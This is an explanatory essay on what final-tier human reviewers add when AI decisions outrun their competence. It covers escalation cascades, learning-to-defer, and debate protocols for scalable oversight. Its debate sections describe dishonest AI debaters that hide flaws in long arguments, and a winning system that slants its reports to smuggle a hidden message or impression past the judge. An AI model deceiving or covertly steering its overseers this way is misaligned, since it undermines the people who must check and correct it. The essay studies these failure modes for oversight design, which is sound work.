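# What human review adds when cases exceed human competence

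## How a case reaches a human reviewer, and what it means for it to be too hard

In human review of AI decisions, a person examines what an AI system has decided or recommended and changes it if necessary. Few organisations can afford to have a person review every case, so many use escalation, in which the system decides cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a more expensive decision-maker, with a person as the final stage. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) notes that online platforms moderate content this way. A model catches plainly prohibited posts, and ambiguous ones go to a person who can apply cultural context and common sense.

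Sending unsettled cases to a person made obvious sense while that person was the best judge available. As the strongest models improve, the cases they fail to settle may be ones that people cannot judge well either. It is unclear what a human reviewer contributes in those cases.

### The chain and its thresholds

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) built a three-step system, described in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*. A small, cheap language model answers a question, and the system estimates the chance that the answer is right. One way is to ask a model whether the answer is correct, compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no", and adjust the result using a hundred cases with known answers. If the estimate clears a threshold, the answer stands. Otherwise, a larger, more expensive model answers the question again. The last step depends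 on a separate measure of how uncertain the estimate itself is. If that uncertainty exceeds a set limit, the case goes to a human expert.

A case can also skip the large model. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) calls this *early abstention*. It saves money because small and large models tend to be unsure about the same things.

When the strongest available model does not settle a case, the case goes to a human reviewer, whose decision stands. This last step is the final human tier. A reviewer who decides against the AI's recommendation overrides it.

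The share of cases that get escalated depends on the threshold and the task. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had JEV, a cheap AI judge that returns a verdict and a probability but no text, pick the better of two responses and pass the cases it was less sure of to GPT-6. With a threshold fixed in advance, 31% of 1,610 test pairs went to GPT-6. The two judges together were 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two new, harder sets of questions, with new thresholds, 74% went to GPT-6.

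Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) propose a longer chain for medicine in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*. Cheap models sort the incoming documents, mid-priced models screen them, the best models rule on the ambiguous or risky ones, and people see only those that are still unresolved or carry high stakes. Zabolotnii and colleagues worry that sending cases straight from a mid-priced model to a person would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. The design is a proposal that has not been tested in a trial, and it is meant to give people fewer but harder cases.

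### When to hand a case over

A body of research called "learning to defer" works out when a machine ought to pass a case on. (Deferral in this sense is the machine handing over. Deference, a person adopting the machine's answer without an independent reason to think it right, is something else.) Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the problem its standard form, and Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, restate the resulting rule. Hand case *x* to the expert when

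P(expert is right | *x*) ≥ P(model is right | *x*)

and otherwise keep it. Suppose a model is 70% likely to be right about a scan. If the radiologist is right on 80% of scans like it, the scan should go to the radiologist. If the radiologist is right on 65%, the model should keep it, even though 70% is not a comfortable figure. With several experts on call, the model keeps the case if it is at least as good as every one of them, as *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves. And where the next decision-maker costs money, the expected drop in errors has to exceed that cost, a condition set out in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023).

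Under this rule, a person who is worse than the model on every case never receives one. However difficult a case is, it goes to a person only if the person is better at it. A small experiment with two AI systems shows what happens without this requirement. In *System Switch* (2026), a model trained to choose commands in a game passed its least confident decisions to a weaker model that reasoned at length. This worked better than passing on random decisions, but at no rate of deferral was accuracy higher than the first model's alone.

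A chain can send cases to people who are no better than the model because a threshold on the model's confidence doesn't compare the two. It depends only on how unsure the model is and takes the expert's ability as given. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) traces this approach to an older rule, due to C. K. Chow, in which a fixed penalty for rejecting a case stands in for the expert's known accuracy. Fanconi and van der Schaar's objective similarly assigns a penalty of 1 to an error that slips through and 0.1 to a case passed to the expert. Leaving computing costs aside, passing on a case lowers the expected penalty whenever the models' chance of error is above 10%, regardless of the expert's ability. Fanconi and van der Schaar also assume that every answer is either right or wrong, and that the human always returns the right one.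 These assumptions are harmless for school science questions, but they matter when the model is 55% likely to be right and the reviewer 50%. The threshold would send that case to the reviewer, while the deferral rule would leave it with the model.

A person can still outperform a very strong model by having information the model lacks. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has looked after a patient for years, compared with a system that has processed millions of publications and records. The part of the system that routes cases also lacks the doctor's extra information, so it cannot reliably identify the cases the doctor would get right. Choosing between the model and the expert also wastes information, so it is sometimes more useful to get a fact from a reviewer than a verdict. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a case in which no way of choosing between the two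 is right more than half the time, while a model that receives the one fact it lacks from the expert is always right.

### The reviewer sees a selected sample

Whatever the escalation rule, the cases that reach the top are not typical. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, measured the difference using 2,100 decisions at Khan Academy about whether a student's explanation met a marking criterion. Three expert raters judged each one, and their majority counted as the right answer. Across all the decisions, Anthropic's large model Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had low enough confidence on 139 of the decisions (7%) to escalate them, and on those the large model's kappa was 0.47.

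A human reviewer placed after the large model would see the cases left after that. Part of the drop probably comes from the answer key, though, because the small model was less confident where the three experts had split two to one. Some of these cases were therefore hard because competent people disagree about them.

The way cases are selected for review can also make reviewers less accurate. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. When the system kept about nine in ten cases, the methods passed between 38% and 48% of the rare-class scans to the human. The researchers then had 226 people sort 150 galaxy images as smooth or not. People given a batch dominated by one kind of image were less accurate on that kind than people given a balanced batch, apparently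 because they expected a mixture and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. The researchers had removed ambiguous images beforehand, so difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

Reviewers' accuracy also varies with the time of day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% by late morning. A reviewer's record on ordinary cases therefore poorly predicts how they will do at the final human tier.

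### Four ways a case can be too hard

"Beyond human competence" covers at least four situations, and they call for different remedies.

A reviewer may be able to check an answer they couldn't have found themselves. Hardly anyone could split a twelve-digit number into its two prime factors by hand, but anyone with patience can check a proposed pair by multiplying them.

In other cases, the person can check the answer only with help. A reviewer asked whether a very long program leaks customer data may be unable to tell alone, but may see the fault once a second AI points to the line. One organised form of such help is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge.

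Some answers are too hard for a person to check even with help. For example, a model might advise against an operation because of faint patterns across millions of patient records. No single record confirms the advice, the reviewer has to take every explanation of it on trust, and the outcome won't be known for ten years.

Finally, a case may have no expert answer because it raises a question of values. More medical knowledge will not settle whether the last intensive-care bed should go to the younger patient or to the one who has waited longer.

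The deferral rule handles some of these four situations better than others. If it uses the person's unaided success rate, it will undervalue someone who can check an answer they could not have found themselves. On a question of values, there is no true answer for the person or the model to match, so the rule's probabilities have no meaning. A low confidence score also does not indicate which situation produced it.

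Checking can also be hard. Li and colleagues found that JEV, a machine judge, came within three points of GPT-6 wherever it could reach a verdict from the text alone. It trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where a judge has to work the verdict out. A human checker who has to redo the work is in much the same position.

### Hard for the model, hard for people

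A chain escalates the cases that are hard for the model. Those cases may not be hard for people, and we need evidence to know how much the two kinds of difficulty overlap.

On exam questions, what models get wrong and what people find hard overlap rather little. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 21 language models with field-test results from real students on four exams. The rank correlation between what the models got wrong and what students found hard ranged from 0.13 on the US medical licensing exam to 0.39 on SAT mathematics. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were each solved by more than 90% of the models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 on word puzzles from the *New York Times*. The mismatch can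 also appear in basic skills. In *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which gives models the same cognitive tasks as children, people did relatively better at addition and models at fractions.

The exam data give little sign that people are strong where models are weak, although a weak correlation leaves room for it. Of the questions that students found easiest, the share that most of the models failed was between 0% and 1.3%. Almost all of the mismatch came from questions that were hard for people and easy for models. However, exams put everything relevant on the page, which removes the advantage that a family doctor gets from private knowledge. Burleigh's marking data also point to more agreement on difficulty, since the small model was less confident on the decisions that took the human raters longer. Error overlap, the extent to which people and the AI go wrong on the same cases, is what matters for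 the final human tier, and it has to be measured on the cases that reach that tier.

### What the person might be there for

So far we have discussed the reviewer only as a source of right answers. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law treats people placed inside automated decisions, distinguishes nine roles that lawmakers may want those people to fill.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
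|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias, or a poor fit to the circumstances | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate for a patient who refuses transfusions |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes the controls from a faulty autopilot |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An official explains a refusal of parole |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as a person | A human decides a serious matter about someone's life |
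| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | A physician keeps responsibility for a diagnosis |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | An official whose presence ticks a box |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A person approves each high-speed trade |
| Warm body | Keep a human job | A driver stays in an automated truck |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | An adviser enters a client's details and explains the result |

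Only some of these roles concern accuracy. The corrective role does, and it can matter a great deal. When Michigan let software accuse people of unemployment fraud with no human involved, an audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person reviewed them. But Crootof and colleagues point out that a regulator may want a person present for other reasons, even if performance suffers somewhat.

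The roles also have different requirements. A reviewer who corrects errors needs the power to change the result. One who justifies a decision doesn't need that power, but does need insight into how the machine reached the decision. One who absorbs blame only needs to be present. When a case is too hard, the reviewer therefore can't correct errors and may not be able to justify the decision honestly, but can still add friction. One person often fills several roles at once, and the stated role is not always the real one. For example, a profession that wants to protect jobs can easily claim that its concern is catching errors.

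There are five views on what a reviewer can contribute in such cases. Some people think reviewers can still judge them if AI systems give the right kind of help. Others value review for its legitimacy, because a decision about people's lives should be made by someone who is entitled to make it and answerable for it. A third group thinks sign-off has become a ritual in which reviewers approve what they cannot assess. A fourth would remove the reviewer wherever AI judges better, because they think overrides then add mistakes. A fifth would keep a human veto even over a more accurate AI, as long as nobody can verify what it is aiming at.

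## The view that people can still decide, given the right help

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Many researchers in this field think a person can rule correctly on a question they could never have answered themselves. They reason that judging a dispute takes less skill than answering the question, provided the two sides have to keep arguing until they reach a point the judge can check. If they are right, a reviewer at the final human tier could still exercise real judgment.

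### Juries and disagreeing experts

Courts have long asked people to do something similar. Jurors with no medical training listen to two doctors who contradict each other, and decide which one to believe. Learned Hand, later a well-known American judge, thought this made little sense. In *Historical and Practical Considerations Regarding Expert Testimony* (1901), he pointed out that courts call experts because jurors lack the experience to draw the conclusion themselves. When the experts disagree, the jurors have to choose between two conclusions that rest on the experience they lack. Hand wanted a board of experts, or a single expert called by neither side, to advise the jury.

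A century later, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what a novice in this position can reasonably rely on. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the two experts give, how many other experts agree with each, how third parties rate their competence (including through degrees and accreditation), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

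All five have weaknesses. A novice often can't follow the technical premises. They may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, but that expert may only be quicker-witted. Agreement among many experts adds little if they all took their opinion from the same person. Goldman was more hopeful about track records, because anyone can check some expert claims later. A novice can't calculate the date of the next eclipse but can check the sky on the predicted day.

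Little of this helps a reviewer who has to choose between two AI systems. If both are copies of one model, they have the same credentials and record, and agreement from more copies would add little. The reviewer is left mostly with the arguments, and debate is an attempt to find rules under which those are enough to decide well.

### How a debate runs

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game between two AI systems. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Because one system's win is the other's loss, each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

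Suppose two systems debate where a judge should go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge likes warm weather and leans towards Bali. The first system then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement could reverse the judge's opinion, so the judge shouldn't rule as soon as they feel sure. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

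The exchange follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A beginner can't tell whether a champion's move was good, but can watch two champions play the game out from there and count the score.

Irving and colleagues also see legal argument as a useful analogy, with two differences. In debate, both systems can argue for the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. A debater also wins by refuting any one of the opponent's points, whereas a lawyer who did that would still have to deal with the others. Debate's success depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an open empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

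Debate was designed mainly as a way to train AI systems. Once trained, a system could answer without debating. A reviewer at the final human tier, however, would need to see a debate about the case under review.

### Checking one step in a million

The same paper describes how a judge can settle a dispute about a very long calculation. The calculation might have 1,048,576 steps, with a fixed rule producing each step from the one before. A judge who checked one step per second would need twelve days without a break to check them all.

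In a debate, one system (the claimant) states the final result and the state of the computation halfway through, after step 524,288. If the final result is wrong, either the halfway state is wrong or the result doesn't follow from it. The other system (the challenger) says which half contains the mistake. The claimant then states the midpoint of that half, the challenger chooses again, and the disputed stretch falls to 262,144 steps, then to 131,072. After twenty halvings, only one step is left. The claimant has already committed to the states before and after that step, so the judge applies the rule once to check whether the first leads to the second.

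The judge can decide this game without understanding the whole computation, by checking the one step the challenger leads them to. An honest claimant wins because that step will be correct whichever one the challenger picks. A dishonest claimant loses if the challenger can tell, at each halving, which half contains the mistake.

This version works only when the rule involves no randomness. If some steps are random, a dishonest claimant can choose their outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable.

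### What the theorems say, and what they assume

Irving and colleagues proved that debate with perfect play can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The class includes finding the best move in a version of Go with a turn limit. A judge working alone can handle only questions that are quick to answer, and a judge who sees one proposed solution can handle those whose solutions are quick to check. Each further round of argument adds harder questions.

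The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also assumes that the judge is a fast algorithm that makes no mistakes about the statements it assesses. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve all of it.

Their only experiment also used a machine as the judge, an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two systems argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. If the liar could switch digits, the honest one won 74.4% of the time.

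*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity (DQC) as the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict every time. The paper proves that for every problem in PSPACE, this number grows only logarithmically with the length of the question in bits. The exact class of problems for which this holds is slightly wider, because it also allows the judge a fixed set of hints for each question length.

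The saving comes from cross-examination. The claimant writes out the result of every elementary operation in the calculation. The challenger names one operation whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the challenger's pointer, then looks up three values: the output and the two inputs. For a calculation with *s* operations, this gives

DQC ≤ log₂(*s*) + 3

A judge therefore needs to inspect at most 23 bits for a calculation with 1,048,576 operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number at around 20 for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. That is close to the minimum, because a judge needs at least log₂(*n*) bits when every bit of an *n*-bit question matters. But by their own formula, a calculation with a trillion operations could require 43 bits, which is still very few.

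This result again assumes all-powerful debaters. The claimant may have to write an extremely long transcript, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. The result again assumes a judge who knows the structure of the calculation and never misreads a value. A human judge must also understand what each value refers to, and the count doesn't include that effort.

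### Flaws that neither side can find

All these results depend on a challenger that can locate the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that challengers often cannot. When people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was flawed, though neither knew where the flaw was.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that its makers produced by multiplying two secret primes. A dishonest debater wants to argue that it has no prime factors, so it picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and no factor above X. The honest debater can run a quick test that proves factors exist, so at least one of the two claims must be false. To say which one, it would have to know where a factor lies, which is extremely hard to find out. If it guesses, the dishonest debater divides the chosen range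 again, and the debate almost certainly ends on a small range that contains no factor. The judge checks that range, finds no factor, and rules for the dishonest debater.

The million-step computation has the same weakness. If it contains a single bad step and the challenger has to guess at every halving, the chance of reaching that step is one in 1,048,576.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that the RSA case would fool a judge for long, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for factors. The physics arguments were more troublesome, and a dishonest debater could construct them by following a set procedure. The debater starts from a false answer and picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. It argues for that sub-claim, then repeats the process. After enough rounds, it has several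 false sub-claims to build on but doesn't know which ones are false. Barnes and Christiano could construct arguments like this for every physics question they were studying.

An honest argument can look just the same to the judge. It may also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can insist that it contains an error somewhere. One honest argument that Barnes and Christiano mapped out had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

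They concluded that a judge can trust two kinds of argument. Some are small enough that random checking would find a flaw. Others are robust enough that only many flaws together could make the conclusion false. They also thought that many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

### Protocols that survive a hidden flaw

One way to avoid the problem is to have the claimant write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which the debaters have limited computing power and human judgment is a black box that returns an answer when consulted. In one example, an AI system writes a long legal contract, and a person judges only a small, fixed number of passages, however long the contract is. But the debaters have to produce the complete argument in a form that a very patient human could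 check from beginning to end. For hard questions that argument may be too long to produce, and debate was attractive because nobody would have to write it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short format but changes the challenger's job. The claimant (the "prover") still breaks its claim into sub-claims. The challenger (the "estimator") now gives a probability for each sub-claim instead of having to say which one is false. The claimant then has to pick a sub-claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low.

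Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false, but neither side knows which. The challenger can give each a 90% chance of being true and still reject the whole argument. The claimant must then show that some estimate is off. It will probably pick a true sub-claim, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. Its reward depends on the size of the error, so a claimant gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw from everyone, including itself.

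An overcautious challenger could use the same tactic against true arguments, by assigning low probabilities to many of their sub-claims. To protect an honest claimant, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require its argument to be stable. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then the conclusion must satisfy

P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

for some small number ρ. Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is whatever most studies find. One study in six would have to be flawed to overturn it, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. This makes ρ equal to 4. If an argument has ten steps and needs all of them, ρ is 10.

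Under these conditions, an honest claimant can win, and an honest challenger can beat a dishonest claimant on average, even when the dishonest argument is unstable. The protocol rejects true arguments that have no stable version because it has no way to distinguish them from false ones. The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and they are now among the paper's authors.

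The challenger is supposed to need an amount of computation comparable to the claimant's, but that amount also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each stage. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only for arguments that divide into a few parts at a time.

### The October 2026 protocol and its limit

The three researchers who corrected the theorem then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain it with a claim that is true if most of the sound papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the claimant says 66 are sound and supportive. If the overall claim is false, the real number is 49 or fewer, so at least 17 of the 66 are misdescribed. A challenger that doesn't know which ones are misdescribed can pick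 one of the 66 at random and have a better than one in four chance of finding one.

If the claimant had said 50 of the 99, one bad paper would overturn the conclusion, and the challenger might have to check all 50. The protocol lets the challenger object that the argument is too fragile. If it is more fragile than an agreed limit, the claimant loses immediately.

When the argument has several levels, the challenger samples a sub-claim at each level until it reaches one that a person can judge. A single run through *d* levels has at least a 1/ρ*ᵈ* chance of catching a false claim. With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the false claim, and about 300 runs raise that chance to 99%.

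Prover-estimator debate gives the honest challenger a winning strategy only on average over many questions, and that strategy depends on how the claimant plays. In the new protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. This matters at the final human tier, where a reviewer must decide a single case and a guarantee that holds only on average is little reassurance.

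Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better. On a question whose best argument has sensitivity ρ at each of *d* levels, the judge and an honest challenger together need to consult that judgment on the order of ρ*ᵈ* times. If each of the 1,048,576 steps in the earlier computation called for a separate human judgment, and a mistake in any of them would change the result, every halving would produce a claim that fails if either half fails, so ρ would be 2. Over twenty levels, that requires about 2²⁰ consultations, as many as there are steps, so debate would save none. Doing better would require something like access to the inner workings of human judgment, which Li and colleagues think is implausible, although they leave open other ways of relaxing the black-box assumption.

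A separate line of work reaches much the same boundary without debate. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two systems of equal ability with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. They replace the pair with a single untrusted system that proves its answer to a checker. In one of their two settings, the checker needs to consult human judgment only a few times, provided the answer would stay the same if a small share of the judgments behind it were wrong. Other researchers had already shown that such proofs cannot work for every computation, because some answers depend on every judgment being right. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority view.

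### A correct verdict can come with a slanted picture

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when a debate leads the judge to the right verdict, the winning system may have used it for another purpose. In the paper's example, two systems debate whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and the system arguing so wins. Many different pieces of evidence would have proved the point, and the winner chose ones that suggest poor maintenance was to blame. The judge comes away with the impression that it was, although nobody debated the cause.

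The analysis covers a version of the 2023 protocol in which the claimant reports a probability at every step and the challenger objects if a report is too far off. The claimant can shift each report slightly, in a direction that depends on the hidden message. If the shifts are small enough, the claimant's chance of winning barely changes. The amount of information that gets through grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds multiplied by the square of the shift, up to the full message. A claimant that halves its shift to avoid detection can therefore make up for it by taking four times as many rounds.

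Holland and colleagues propose letting the challenger also object to a steady drift across many rounds. They prove that an unbiased claimant with a true claim would still win at least 60% of the time, while one whose drift exceeds the new threshold would win less than 1% of the time. This gives the judge extra work and doesn't stop smaller drifts. The analysis covers what a transcript reveals and doesn't measure how far real judges would be swayed. But it means a reviewer who wants to rely on anything in a debate beyond the verdict needs a separate reason to trust it.

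### Questions outside the guarantees

Fragile arguments are the clearest gap. A contract can be one of these, because a single misplaced comma may cost a company millions, and the claim that the contract is sound then depends on every clause. The 2023 protocol covers that case only if the debaters can write out the full argument. (A mathematical proof also depends on every step, but when it is in a formal language a machine can check them all.)

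Other questions have no suitable argument. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning and knowledge that comes from seeing patterns in a large amount of data, and debate is designed for the first. An experienced doctor may be justifiably 90% sure of a diagnosis but unable to write down steps that a layperson could verify. The same goes for a model whose advice rests on faint patterns in millions of patient records. Debate also can't help if the judge has no way to see the deciding fact. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two systems can't usefully debate the result of a coin toss if nobody ever reveals the coin.

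The theorems also assume that the judge's final answer is correct. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a debater could open with a false claim that the judge believes. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, or selecting people who are less prone to this bias. Finding out how well real people judge debates requires experiments.

Questions of value are harder to fit into these models, which treat human judgment as a function that returns one answer to each question, or at least gives each answer a stable probability. Two thoughtful reviewers may disagree about who should get the last intensive-care bed. A debate could correct their factual mistakes about the patients, but the outcome would still depend on which reviewer was the judge.

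## The view that human review gives decisions legitimacy

Some people would keep a human reviewer who was no more accurate than the AI. They think a correct decision can still be wrong to impose on someone if the decision-maker had no right to make it. Debate, by contrast, is useful only if it leads reviewers to the right answer.

In the political philosophy book *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls a state's commands legitimate when the process that produced them makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. This normative legitimacy differs from perceived legitimacy, people's belief that a decision was fair, which surveys can measure.

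Suppose an AI system reads a bus driver's brain recordings and concludes that he has epilepsy. His own doctor disagrees. If the diagnosis stands, the licensing authority will take away his licence. A physician at the authority makes the final decision, but she knows she is worse than the AI at reading such recordings. Why should she be the one to decide?

*The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed a right to a human decision. Some proposals for this right would let people contest an AI's decision before a human reviewer, and others would let them opt for a human decision from the start. A third kind would exclude machines from certain decisions entirely, and is the only one that would put a person on every case.

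### A judge who could stand trial

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend keeping people in some of these roles. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, judgment should be a form of self-rule, with citizens judging one another as equals.
2. This requires that whoever judges could one day be on the receiving end of the same kind of judgment.
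3. An AI system never could.
4. Some judgments should therefore stay with people, even if machines come to produce better results.

Their main example is the criminal jury. They write that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants, because a human juror who votes to convict knows that she could be a defendant herself.

None of these premises depends on the reviewer's competence, so the argument still applies when a case is too hard for her. The physician could develop seizures and come before the same authority, whether or not she can read the recordings. But it is less clear what her vulnerability adds if she can't read them. It may make her more careful, but being careful won't enable her to determine whether the driver has epilepsy. At most, it could affect how much doubt she is willing to accept when ruling against him.

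Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts the requirement for human judges but thinks it is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, if the worry is that judges will treat defendants carelessly, regular audits might catch carelessness in an AI. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, think mercy is one end that no machine could achieve, even in principle.

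A reviewer can show mercy without understanding the evidence, because mercy softens the consequences of a finding without changing the finding. But mercy can put other people at risk, such as the driver's passengers if the physician lets him keep his licence out of sympathy. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), the most thorough attack on the idea of such a right, argues that nobody can be entitled to mercy because it is discretionary. That is a good objection to an individual right, but a legislature might still want a legal system with some room for mercy.

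Role-reversibility requires a person on every case it covers, because it concerns who judges. Having citizens write the rules for an AI judge would probably not satisfy it. It applies most naturally to criminal punishment, and it is harder to say why it should extend to every benefit claim or licence.

### Reasons that someone can answer

Another argument is that officials who coerce people or refuse them benefits owe them reasons. Giving reasons shows respect and lets the person reply. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose application for federal housing assistance failed because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. No one caught the mistake until one person took the trouble to look into the result.

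On this view, the affected person must receive reasons, be able to dispute them, and be able to turn to someone who can change the decision. It isn't obvious that the reviewer has to be human, or that having a human reviewer is enough. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan to have an AI system draft rulings on unemployment appeals from hearing transcripts and documents, which would cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee reviews each draft and signs it if they agree. If they disagree, they revise it and the agency investigates the discrepancy. Claimants therefore get written reasons that a person has signed and software first drafted.

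A referee who understands the case can adopt the draft as their own, but one who doesn't understand it can't defend the reasons or tell whether a claimant's reply defeats them. In the driver's case, the physician could honestly write only that the system found a pattern she can't see. The driver could still tell her things she can check, such as that the recording belongs to another patient or that he was taking a drug known to distort the results. The argument therefore holds in part, because a reviewer who can't assess the diagnosis may still be able to correct the file.

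Huq doubts that even this justifies a right to a human decision. Wealth and education affect who complains. Some complaints, unlike Catherine Taylor's, will be false, and a reviewer can't easily tell which. Reversing a correct refusal also harms others, such as the needy applicant who would otherwise have received the benefit. Where the law allows only a fixed list of facts to count, anything else the person says is irrelevant. If a system regularly lacks some relevant fact, Huq would rather add it for everyone than have reviewers supply it one appeal at a time.

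That last reply works for facts that matter in many cases, but not for a mislabelled recording, which no improvement in the training data would reveal. Somebody or something has to hear the complaint, so the duty to give reasons supports a route of appeal. It doesn't require a person to look at every case, and an AI that could investigate complaints and reverse decisions might handle many of the appeals.

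Huq also rejects the assumption that a human hearing is more dignified. An official may rush a welfare claimant or dislike them, and some people would rather not expose their troubles to a powerful stranger. The state also doesn't always explain its decisions now. The US Supreme Court turns down appeals without giving reasons, and a defendant with no legal training may find a criminal court as hard to understand as an algorithm.

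### Systems that citizens cannot follow

The demand for reasons can also apply to a whole system of government. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do and understand. His argument has two premises:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both.

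This reliance therefore threatens legitimacy, however good the results. Danaher illustrates the problem with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space. Unrelated products sit side by side, and workers can find them only by following a route the software plots. The workers know why the system exists, but they couldn't run it or check it themselves. Danaher thinks that knowing a system's purpose is not enough when the state uses it to coerce people. Taxpayers should be able to examine the factors that lead an algorithm to select someone for an audit, though not necessarily every detail of how it works.

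Danaher gives two reasons to expect human review to fail, though it looks like the natural remedy. If the system is too complex to interpret, the reviewer can't review it. If specialists can interpret it, everyone else, including the courts, has to take their word for it, so experts rule instead of algorithms. He doubts that giving each citizen an AI assistant would solve this, because a person who relies on one may get the answer without understanding it, as with a calculator.

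Danaher's argument therefore gives little support for letting the physician have the final say, since neither she nor the driver can follow the system. It instead supports a single rule for all cases, that public bodies use only systems people can understand. He concedes that such a rule could sacrifice some of the benefits, and he doesn't think the loss of understanding always outweighs them.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that Danaher oversimplifies. It claims that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads someone to breach the public's rights or duties owed to the public, and that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have those duties in the relevant sense. Even if that is right, the licensing authority that chose to use the AI does have such duties, presumably including a duty to know whether the system works.

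### Knowing best and being in charge

Even if everyone accepted that the AI was the better judge, Estlund argues, that alone wouldn't give it the right to decide. He calls the step from "she knows what should be done" to "she should rule" the expert/boss fallacy. A surgeon knows more than her patient about the operation, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

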